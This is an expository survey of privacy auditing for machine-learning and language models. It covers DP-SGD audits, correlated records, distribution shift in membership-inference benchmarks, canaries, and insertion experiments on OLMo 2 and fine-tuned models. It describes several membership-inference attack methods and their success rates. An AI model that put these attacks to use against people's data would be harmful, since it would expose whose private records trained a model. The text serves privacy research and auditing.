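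In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audit DP-SGD without making yes-or-no guesses. Their auditor sees every training step and gives each canary its own parameter. A canary's score is the sum of the noisy gradients for that parameter over the whole run. The score is only noise unless the canary was included, in which case it also contains the canary's own gradient from each step that used it. Over thousands of steps, both kinds of score closely follow normal curves.

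In one of their settings, with 2,500 training steps, the formulas give a curve centred at 0 for canaries that are out and one centred at 4.1 for those that are in, both with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Someone who guessed "in" for every score above the midpoint would be right about 78% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of only about 1.3. Extreme scores give the strongest evidence of leakage, but they are rare. Agrawal and colleagues estimate both curves from all the scores, allow for the uncertainty in those estimates, and calculate the smallest ε that fits.

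They compared the audits on correct DP-SGD code with a promised ε of 8, and on three versions with deliberate mistakes. The last three columns give lower bounds.

| Version of the code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for gradients half the real size limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
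| Twice as many training steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records used twice as often as the ε calculation assumes | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects a mistake if its bound exceeds 8. The original audit detects none of the three mistakes, the paired version detects two, and the full-score audit detects all three. With 100 canaries, the full-score audit also gave higher bounds than the older audits did with almost 2,500.

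The full-score audit's higher bounds are valid only if the scores follow normal curves, whereas the original audit is valid however the scores are distributed. With δ = 0.00001, the full-score result depends on outcomes too rare to observe with 5,000 canaries, so the auditor has to rely on the assumed curves' tails. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of excluded canaries with simulations and found close agreement except at the extremes, where there were few scores to compare. Their method also needs access to every training step, so an outside auditor who can only query the finished model can't use it.

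## Relatives, duplicates and people with several records

A leave-one-out baseline assumes that the person left out is independent of everyone who remains. Francis and Wagner illustrate how this can fail, using two people, Mary and Nate, whose data are identical. The auditor removes Nate and uses a baseline predictor to guess his hidden attribute. Mary's record is still there, so the predictor can guess correctly by copying her value. That doesn't show that anyone could have guessed Nate's attribute from general patterns.

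The copied answer raises the baseline and makes the release look safer than it is. Suppose an attack is right about 85% of its targets, and general patterns alone would get 70% right. The leakage is (0.85 − 0.70)/0.30, or 0.50. If 30% of the targets have a double like Mary in the data, and the predictor always copies from the double, the baseline rises to 79% and the measured leakage falls to 0.29, even though the release and the attack haven't changed.

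If a share d of targets have a double, a baseline of b rises to b + d(1 − b), so the error is small when doubles are rare. Francis estimates that if 1% of the removed people have a dependent record in the data, the baseline will be off by about 1%. The error can be large in a bank's data, where many customers share joint accounts.

The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes an extreme version of the problem in a proposed privacy definition, which accepts a release if someone could have produced much the same output from the data without the target's record. When records are strongly correlated, that person can work out the missing record from the others and restore the whole dataset, so the definition treats publishing the raw data as private. An attribute audit can fail in the same way. If everyone has a double, the baseline is always right, as is an attack on the raw data,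 so the audit finds no leakage.

### What counts as one person's data

The most obvious dependent records are those about the same person. If a hospital keeps one row per visit and the auditor removes only one of a patient's 20 visits, the other 19 still show the patient's age, sex and usual diagnoses. Francis therefore requires the auditor to remove all of a target's records and, in a social network, all of the target's links.

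Deleting a person's records and links may still leave traces of them in the data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) discusses an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then become linked. If the auditor deletes Bob and all his links, the link between Alice and Charlie remains, although it would not exist without him. An auditor can find Bob's own links in the data, but needs a model of how friendships form to find the links he caused. Tschantz and colleagues suggest stating such models openly and testing the release under several of them.

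Most work on differentially private language models guarantees privacy for one training example at a time, according to *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). An example is a single sequence of text, such as an email, and one person may have written hundreds. The paper compares two ways of fine-tuning language models with guarantees for each user instead.

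- **Group privacy** applies the rule for groups of people to one person's records, and multiplies ε by the largest number of records that any user has. If ε is 0.5 for one email, it is 10 for someone with 20 emails, which is too high to promise much.
- **User-wise DP-SGD** limits the combined gradient of each user's records at every training step. Someone with 20 emails can then pull the model no further in one step than someone with a single email.

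An audit of a user-level guarantee should likewise flip one coin per person. If the auditor flips a separate coin for each of a person's 20 emails, about ten will be in the training data however any one coin lands. Each guess then tests the effect of adding one more email to a model already trained on about ten from the same person.

Testing whole users also lets the attacker combine weak evidence. Suppose each person has 20 emails, and including an email raises its score by half a standard deviation on average. An attacker who judges one email has an advantage of about 0.20. If the noise in the 20 scores is independent, an attacker who adds them up has an advantage of about 0.74. But with 10,000 emails from 500 people, the audit has only 500 coin flips to guess, so it is harder to rule out that the attacker succeeded by luck.

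### Testing the baseline with copied records

An auditor can look for other people's dependent records and remove them too. Francis and Wagner suggest searching for one or two records that are much more similar to the target's than any others. Dependent records are easy to find when joint customers share an account number, but harder to find for relatives. The auditor may also remove a record that should stay, because the closest record to someone from a rare group may belong to a stranger and be the only fair evidence about that person.

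They consider it simpler to choose a predictor that doesn't follow single records closely. In their first test, they duplicated 10%, 50% or all of the records in the bank customer data and fitted simple linear models. The copies made little difference to baseline precision for 18 of the 20 attributes, and had a modest but clear effect on the other two, both continuous.

Francis later ran a harsher test on the categorical columns of nine tables, which gave 109 combinations of table and hidden attribute. For each combination, the test used 1,000 people whose value for that attribute appeared in less than 10% of the rows. Such values are usually hard to predict, so copies could raise precision considerably. Francis removed each person's record, put 1, 2, 5 or 10 copies of it back under other identities, and compared the resulting baseline with one fitted without copies.

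With a random forest's default settings, the copies had a large effect. Even one copy can matter because each tree normally learns from its own random draw of the data, which includes any given record about 63% of the time. Most of the trees therefore learn from Mary's record, and any of those can put Nate in a group with her alone and return her value.

Francis then repeated the test with the forest tuned to avoid overfitting, with at least ten records in every group and 200 trees instead of 100. This removed most of the error when each person had one or two copies. The other records in a group can easily outweigh one copy of Nate's record, but they may not outweigh ten.

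Tuning also lowers baseline precision by about 10% even without copies, so the measured leakage is too high. The table adds the tuned forest to the earlier example, in which the attack is right 85% of the time and 30% of targets have a double.

| Baseline predictor | Baseline precision | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, doubles removed | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Default settings, doubles left in | 0.79 | 0.29 |
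| Tuned settings, assuming doubles have no effect | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The first row gives the correct answer. Leaving the doubles in could lead a data holder to publish something unsafe, and tuning could lead them to withhold something safe. Francis recommends removing dependent records or using a classifier that isn't sensitive to them.

Removing doubles is better when the auditor can identify them reliably. Otherwise, whether to tune the predictor depends on how common doubles are. In this example, tuning produces the larger error unless more than about 23% of targets have a double. If the correct baseline were 0.30 instead of 0.70, that threshold would be about 4%, because a copied answer raises the baseline more when the predictor would usually have been wrong. An auditor who doesn't know how many doubles there are can run the test with and without tuning. If the release passes even with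 the tuned predictor's lower baseline, doubles are unlikely to be the reason it passed.

### Does differential privacy assume independent records?

Theorists have had a similar argument about differential privacy. In 2011, Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that when records are correlated, an attacker who sees the output can learn more about a participant than people often take the guarantee to allow. Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, which shares its title with their paper, also covers definitions meant for correlated data, including a framework called Pufferfish. Such definitions limit how far a release can change an attacker's beliefs, and they require assumptions about how people's data are related.

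Tschantz and colleagues explain the dispute using an example in which a mother and son, Ada and Byron, take part in a survey about a genetic disease. The survey publishes the number of people with the disease after adding enough noise to limit the effect of changing one person's answer to a factor of e^ε. In the simplest version, Byron has the disease if and only if Ada does.

If Ada has the disease, the true count is therefore two higher than if she doesn't, and the probability of a given result can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε) between the two cases. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that Ada has the disease could become 88% sure, compared with at most 73% if only her answer were counted.

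Tschantz and colleagues dispute several authors' conclusion that differential privacy implicitly assumes either independent records or an attacker who already knows everyone else's data. They distinguish observing a fact about Ada, a survey respondent, from changing it, and they distinguish Ada's health from the answer she gives the survey.

| What happens | Answers affected | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
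| Someone changes Ada's answer | Ada's | e^ε |
| Someone changes Ada's genes before Byron's birth | Ada's and Byron's | e^(2ε) |
| Someone changes Byron's genes | Byron's | e^ε |
| An attacker compares worlds in which Ada does or doesn't have the disease | Evidence from both | e^(2ε) |

Differential privacy guarantees only the limit in the first row. Tschantz and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to limiting the effect of changing any one person's data, whatever population the data come from. This limit doesn't require people's data to be independent, because changing Ada's answer to the survey doesn't change Byron's. Limiting what an attacker can *learn* about Ada does require an extra assumption. Both sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which guarantee people should expect.

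A leave-one-out audit measures the causal effect of a record on a model or release. When an auditor deletes Ada's record and keeps Byron's, the change in the output is the effect of her record, however closely the two people are related. But that effect may not include everything the release reveals about her. A small effect may mean that the release protects Ada, or that it exposes her through Byron's record.

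An agency also has limited control over what relatives reveal. Jarmin and colleagues point out that people can do what they like with their own information, and want a risk measure under which one person's decision to publish does not greatly change everyone else's risk. They call the opposite "brittleness". For example, if a statistics office publishes the combined sales of the only two firms in a market, either firm can subtract its own sales and find the other's. Differential privacy limits what Ada's answer adds even if every other participant publishes theirs, but it can't stop her relative Byron from announcing that he has an inherited disease.

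Staying out of the data may not help much either. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Like the link between smoking and cancer, it would apply to people whether or not they took part, even if researchers trained it with differential privacy. Anyone worried about this would have to persuade other people not to take part. Tschantz and colleagues therefore see a use for both readings of differential privacy. The causal reading helps a person decide whether to contribute data, and the reading based on what attackers learn helps all the participants judge what they are creating together.

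### Passages that a model can complete after their removal

Duplicates are especially hard to define in text, where two passages can differ by a name, a date or a comma. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether deleting a passage from the training data stops a language model from reproducing it.

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
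2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the passages for which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 passages.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The share was fairly stable across four model sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

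Liu and colleagues then also deleted partial matches. In the strictest version, they removed any 50-token stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model still completed about 1% of the passages. This filter removed 31% of all the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact copies, so it deleted much text that had little to do with any of the passages.

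Most of the passages that survived exact deletion were not original. One is about the origins and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family, and the same website has pages with the same wording for other surnames. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. After stricter filtering, more of the surviving passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a different model, also found that many memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

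Researchers commonly call a text a member if it shares a long enough run of tokens with the training data. Liu and colleagues show that someone can deliberately get around this definition. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In some copies they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. After fine-tuning on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete one of the original texts word for word. A search for long exact matches would have found nothing. Cutting a text into short overlapping pieces worked much less well.

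In a membership audit, a passage with no exact match in the training data may therefore not be a clean non-member. If the model learned it from near-copies and the attack flags it, the auditor will count a false positive, and the measured leakage will be too low. The error has the same cause as the one with Mary and Nate. Training can also make a model more confident about related documents that it never saw, even if it can't complete them. A correct completion also doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training data.

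The result also shows that deletion has limits. Retraining without a text is the usual standard for making a model forget it, but when Liu and colleagues did this, many of the passages still appeared in the output. Similarly, if someone asks a company to delete an email, a model retrained without it may still reproduce its text if other people's replies quote it.

No single overlap length solves this problem, because a long one misses near-copies and a short one matches common phrases and general patterns that a model could learn without the person's data. Liu and colleagues suggest that tests should sometimes treat a group of similar texts as one unit. For an email, that group would include every reply that quotes it, whoever wrote the reply.

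## Language models that kept no holdout set

A one-run audit works because the auditor decides at random, before training starts, whether to include each example being tested. Most large language models were trained without this step. Their developers use as much text as they can collect, often without disclosing what it was, and rarely set aside a random share.

If the developer kept no holdout set, a later auditor has to find non-members elsewhere. The auditor can use texts published after the developer stopped collecting data, because the model can't have trained on them. But these texts also mention newer events, people and products, so an attack that separates them from older texts may only be detecting when a text was written. This is distribution shift, a difference between members and non-members other than membership itself. It causes the same error as testing a model on male construction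 workers from the training data and female ones from outside it.

### Attacks that recognise the date

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how serious the problem was. They built "blind" classifiers, which guess membership from the text alone and never consult the model. On all eight published benchmarks that they examined, a blind classifier beat the best reported attack. The table shows five of them. (arXiv is an online archive of research papers.)

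| Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017 and after 2023 | Members found at a false positive rate of 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Passages from older books and from books published since 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| All earlier arXiv papers and those of the next month | Members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from the months just before and just after the cutoff | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
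| Image captions matched to look alike | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The classifiers were very simple. For the Wikipedia texts, guessing "member" whenever a text's latest date was before 2023 found 52.3% of members, and counting words raised this to 94.7%. In the third row, the classifier guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it never mislabeled a non-member.

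Narrowing the gap to one month helped but did not remove the problem. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template. The caption benchmark used members and non-members that were hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions could still be told apart.

When a blind classifier succeeds on a benchmark, we can't tell from the attacks' scores whether they learned anything from the models. Researchers still use such benchmarks. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) trains the target model further to reconstruct each text, on the theory that members are easier to reconstruct. Its best AUC on the book passages is 0.784, well below the 0.914 that Das and colleagues got by counting words. On a benchmark that pairs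 versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different dates, its best AUC is 0.606.

Distribution shift can also make an attack look worse than it is. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published their training data. They matched members to non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They also dropped any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. A classifier given only the words then did no better than chance at telling members from non-members.

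The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68 on these matched texts. Most of the success came from purpose-built maths exercises, on which the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. On one collection of mathematical web pages, this raised one attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. Badly matched texts can therefore make an audit's result too low as well as too high.

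### Why later texts cannot prove training on a document

Authors who sue AI companies want to show that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership attacks can't prove this for commercial models, however good the attacks become.

An accusation that a model was trained on a document is convincing only if the attack has a low false positive rate. This is the chance that the attack would flag the document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it requires retraining the model without the document many times. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford the computation.

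Testing the attack on other documents does not measure how often it would wrongly flag a particular article. Suppose that, because training is random, half of the models that never trained on the article still have a low loss on it, while every other article the auditor tries has a high loss. The attack flags none of those other articles, so its false positive rate looks like zero, but it would wrongly flag this article for half of the models that never trained on it.

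Some researchers suggest that authors compare a published text with their own unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues answer with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with Leo Osborne as likely as Harry Potter. A developer then deletes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model will probably still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so the unpublished version isn't a fair comparison.

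One of the three kinds of proof that Zhang and colleagues accept is a random canary. A news site might hide a random nine-digit number in the code of an article, then rank all possible numbers by the model's loss on them. If the developer didn't train on the article, the model is independent of the number, and every number had the same chance of being the hidden one. With N possible numbers, the chance that the hidden one is among the k lowest losses is therefore at most k/N. A test that counts a rank in the lowest 1% as proof of training has a false positive rate of at most 1%, and it requires no retraining. The test works only if the number doesn't spread to other pages.

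Watermarks work in a similar way. The author uses a secret random key to slightly favour certain words, then checks whether the model has picked up the same preference.

The third proof is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage. Zhang and colleagues assume that this would almost never happen unless the model had trained on the passage. But the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that training on near-copies can be enough for a model to reproduce a passage, so the wording may have come from someone else's version.

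None of this helps with ordinary documents that are already online without a canary or watermark. For those, the auditor needs either better non-members or a model whose training someone can repeat.

### Data from before and after a checkpoint

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so at any point in the first pass, the texts already used and the texts still to come are random samples of the same collection. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to create a holdout set for a model trained without one.

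1. Take a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved partway through the first pass.
2. Sample members from the data used before the checkpoint.
3. Sample non-members from the data used after it but before the end of the first pass.
4. Check that blind classifiers can't tell the two groups apart.
5. Attack the model as it was at the checkpoint.

For Pythia, a family of open models, they chose step 97,000 and took non-members from the next 1,500 steps. The blind classifiers reached AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, about what guessing would give. Six published attacks did hardly any better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 across five model sizes, none significantly above 0.5. On an older OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.521.

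These results show that much of the attacks' earlier success came from the benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that the models leaked nothing. Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so the standard error of the AUC was about 0.013, and a true AUC of 0.52 could easily have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also lacked the resources to run attacks that train many reference models, which Hayes and colleagues had shown to beat chance on language models.

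Pythia's training collection came with a validation set, but duplicates make it awkward to use. If two nearly identical copies of a rare document are both in the training set, removing duplicates deletes one. If both are in the validation set, and the auditor removes only texts that overlap with the training set, both remain. Rare documents with a near-duplicate are then more common among the non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on sets cleaned this way. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which only the developer can do.

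The checkpoint method needs the training data, the order in which the developer used them, and a saved copy of the model. Most commercial developers publish none of these. The result also applies to the model at the checkpoint, not the one the developer released.

### Correcting for the difference between the groups

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* uses members and non-members that differ, and attempts to correct for the difference. The approach comes from medicine, where researchers who can't run a randomised trial compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and adjust for other differences between the groups. The auditor needs some texts known to be members and some known not to be, but doesn't need control over training.

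The adjustment uses a propensity score, the probability that a text in the audit is a member given only its features:

π(x) = Pr[member | text x].

If members and non-members are equally common and look alike, every text scores 0.5. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a book that mentions a recent event scores close to 0. The auditor estimates the scores with a classifier that has no access to the audited model, much like the blind classifiers Das and colleagues built.

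The global correction treats the auditor as having seen two releases, the texts themselves and the model. If every score lies between η and 1 − η, the texts alone can reveal membership only up to

ε_shift = ln((1 − η)/η).

The auditor runs an ordinary one-run audit and subtracts ε_shift from the resulting lower bound. With scores between 0.2 and 0.8, ε_shift is ln 4, or about 1.39, so if the audit gives a lower bound of 2.0, at least 0.61 of it is due to the model. The corrected bound is valid but loose, because the text whose score is farthest from 0.5 determines how much is subtracted for every text.

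The pointwise correction gives each text its own penalty. For a text with a score of 0.8, an attacker can be right 80% of the time without any model, and at most 92% of the time with a model for which ε = 1. A correct guess about such a text is weak evidence of leakage, so the audit throws most of these guesses away at random. In the version used for the experiments, it keeps each guess with probability

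(smaller of π and 1 − π) / (larger of π and 1 − π).

This keeps every guess about texts that score 0.5, a quarter of the guesses at 0.8, and 1% at 0.99. The number of correct guesses that remain then has the same limit as in a one-run audit with real coin flips.

Both corrections need overlap, meaning that members and non-members must include texts with similar features. If every score is 0 or 1, no calculation can separate leakage from distribution shift. The paper cites an earlier study that compared Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data, with emails from a spam collection. Classifiers told the two apart with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected lower bound was zero.

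With more overlap, the method gives useful results. One experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used artificial text from a second model as non-members. Classifiers could partly tell the real text from the artificial text, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The table gives lower bounds on μ, an alternative to ε. μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between two normal curves that the attacker has to tell apart. The corrected ranges cover six ways of estimating the scores.

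| Passes through the training data | Lower bound without correction | With the pointwise correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The best attacker would be right 82% of the time at a μ of 1.86 but only 63% of the time at a μ of 0.67, so most of the apparent leakage disappears. Because every row uses the same texts, the rise in the corrected bounds probably reflects growing memorisation.

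In a simpler test where the true μ was 0.67, the uncorrected audit overestimated μ once the shift was large enough, while both corrected audits' estimates stayed below 0.67. As the shift grew, the global correction lost its ability to detect leakage much sooner than the pointwise correction.

The weak point is the propensity score. If the classifier misses a difference between the groups that the attack can exploit, the audit counts that difference as leakage. Nobody can prove that a classifier has found every such difference, but publishing the scores lets sceptics look for a better classifier. Overestimating the difference is safe because it only lowers the bound. Even and colleagues apply similar reasoning to measures of an attack's success, replacing the usual advantage and AUC with versions that count only the effect of inclusion.

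Even perfectly matched groups can contain dependent records, such as alternate frames from the same wildlife camera. These records can hide memorisation, as near-copies do in text.

### Inserting documents by coin flip

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It added some documents to the mid-training data of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters, and re-ran that stage. Ai2 had originally trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then, in mid-training, on another 50 billion tokens of selected text.

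They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data and which one stayed out.

Ai2 had published the random seed that fixed the order of its training data, so Banaei and colleagues could start from the same checkpoint and train on the same text in the same order, except where they replaced original text with inserted documents. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens. The model from Ai2's own run with that seed served as the control, since it was trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

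Let L(d) be the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of document d. The document's gain is

τ(d) = L(d) in the new model − L(d) in the control.

The estimated effect of inclusion is the average, over all pairs, of

τ(inserted document) − τ(held-out partner).

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the document was inserted once. Banaei and colleagues had searched all of the model's earlier training data for these documents and replaced any that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it.

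The average effect was small, at 0.0221 nats per token. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an increase of 0.0221 makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and an average this large would almost never occur by chance.

Detecting a particular document was much harder. Ranking documents by their gain gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one candidate in 20 were a member, 83% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. The difference in gain between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect, so the variation between documents obscures the effect.

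Dividing each document's gain by an estimate of its own token-level noise raised the detection rate to 8.8%. For research papers, using more of the text raised the AUC from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

Attacks that did not compare the new model with another reached AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566. The ordinary loss attack scored 0.519, an effect too small for the tests in *CheckMIABench* to detect. That paper's near-chance results are therefore compatible with a real effect that the attacks measure poorly.

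### Papers that gained without being inserted

Training also raised the likelihood of documents that were left out of the data. The table shows the size of this increase and the further increase for documents that were inserted. The detection rates use a separate threshold for each source.

| Source | Tokens inserted | Gain of held-out documents | Extra gain from insertion | Members found at a false positive rate of 1% |
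|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 60.8 million | 0.042 | 0.023 | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia pages | 1.6 million | 0.011 | 0.018 | 8.5%–12.7% |
| StackExchange posts | 0.8 million | 0.007 | 0.025 | 52.0% |

(The token count for Wikipedia leaves out edited versions of pages that the model had already trained on.)

About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv. Training on thousands of extra papers probably taught the model more about how papers are written, which made other papers easier to predict. Small technical differences between the two runs may have contributed, but two of Ai2's own runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average, and the largest shift was in the source with the most insertions.

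An inserted arXiv paper gained about 0.065 in total, and nearly two-thirds of that gain would have occurred even if the paper had not been inserted. The experiment therefore needs the held-out partner, which benefited from the same improvement in predicting papers. Subtracting the partner's gain leaves the average effect of the document's own inclusion. Comparing the inserted documents with the control alone would have roughly doubled the estimate across all sources.

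The result supports the Harry Potter argument, since training on related texts can make a model more familiar with a given text. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had reported a similar problem with individual records. Attacks that correctly flagged a member also tended to flag non-members that resembled it. The attacks could identify a group of similar records that the model had memorised, but not which of those records had been in the training data.

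The experiment inserted all the documents together, so it is not quite a leave-one-out test. The held-out documents gained by very different amounts, and much of this variation would disappear if the two models differed by only one document. An attacker with a true leave-one-out comparison might therefore detect individual documents more often than these figures suggest.

### Other references, repetition and later training

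Nobody outside an experiment like this has a control that matches the released model so closely. Banaei and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with references an outsider might have. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect 80% of the time that training included a collection of documents.

| Reference | AUC | Members found at a false positive rate of 1% | Pairs needed |
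|---|---|---|---|
| The published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| An Ai2 run with a different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The Ai2 run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The run with a different seed kept 92% of the control's advantage over chance, so the attacker doesn't need to know the order of the data. But that run used exactly the same data, which an outsider would struggle to reconstruct for most models.

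The effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The higher rates are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs.

The traces also fade. Documents inserted near the start of mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted near the end kept up to 82%. The two groups were still about equally detectable in the final model, so an auditor who looked only at that model would wrongly conclude that nothing had faded. The late documents had a smaller effect to begin with because the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, fell steadily to zero.

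Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions before releasing it. Banaei and colleagues applied Ai2's full procedure for this to both models, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. It fell most for the most detectable documents, dropping from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts, and rose slightly for arXiv papers. This later training therefore does not protect a collection, but it partly changes which individual documents an attack can find.

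### One document and a whole collection

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the same measurements gave strong evidence about collections but weak evidence about most single documents. Such measurements may therefore be more useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its archive than to a patient who wants to know whether a developer used one letter.

Averaging over many pairs cancels much of the variation between documents. The standard formula for the number of pairs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, is

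n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²,

where d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. Here d is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71, which gives 13 pairs after rounding up. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average scores of 20 members and 20 non-members, the AUC reached 0.990.

Averaging over many documents doesn't cancel a difference they all share. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that had never been in the training data with StackExchange posts as non-members. The test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time, and a larger collection would have made this error even more likely. The figure of 13 therefore applies only to documents with well-matched non-members and a very good reference model, and an ordinary archive has neither.

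Several methods pool weak evidence in this way. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, dataset inference, which scores every example in a suspect dataset, combines the scores, and applies one statistical test. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) pools evidence from the passages of a book or paper to reach a verdict on the whole work.

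One of that framework's benchmarks has about 34 passages from each of 165 books, and membership appears to be based on publication date. Das and colleagues expected this benchmark to have the same flaw as the book passages they tested. Pooling passages would strengthen the clue from the date along with any real evidence of membership. The framework's test on arXiv papers is safer because it uses the training and held-out parts of an existing split.

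In a privacy audit, the collection might be everything one person wrote, as in an audit that flips one coin per user. The auditor would still need similar posts by people whose writing is not in the training data.

Some documents are easy to detect without pooling. With a threshold set for StackExchange alone, the attack found 52% of its posts, which are short and often formulaic. But Banaei and colleagues could identify almost no individual members when they used a single ranking for all sources and kept false accusations to about 5%. Even with the noise-adjusted score, and with members making up half of the candidates, they identified about 54 of the 4,832.

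### Fine-tuned models

Attacks do much better on models fine-tuned on a small dataset. Fine-tuning typically goes over a few thousand records several times, while pretraining goes over trillions of tokens about once. The attacker may also be able to use the original model as an excellent reference, because its developer has often published it.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. When the fine-tuned model predicts a token correctly, the original model usually does too, so comparing the two reveals little. When the fine-tuned model gets a token wrong but still gives it a higher probability than the original model did, that is a sign of memorisation. The attack's score is the sum of the increases in log-probability over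 these tokens, divided by the sum of the decreases. If the increases total 6 and the decreases total 2, the score is 3.

The attack needs one pass through each model and no training. Against GPT-2, fine-tuned three times over on Wikipedia text, it found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 14.0%. Members and non-members came from the same dataset, so the attack could not rely on differences in date.

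The fine-tuning method matters as much as the attack. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. All the models were fine-tuned on the same news articles.

| Model | Members found after ordinary fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

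These rates, also measured at a 1% false positive rate, show that LoRA weakens this attack considerably, though a different attack might recover more.

Developers can usually keep a holdout set when they fine-tune a model, more often than when they train one on the open web. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters has the full list of patients, and can leave out the letters of a random tenth of them before training starts.
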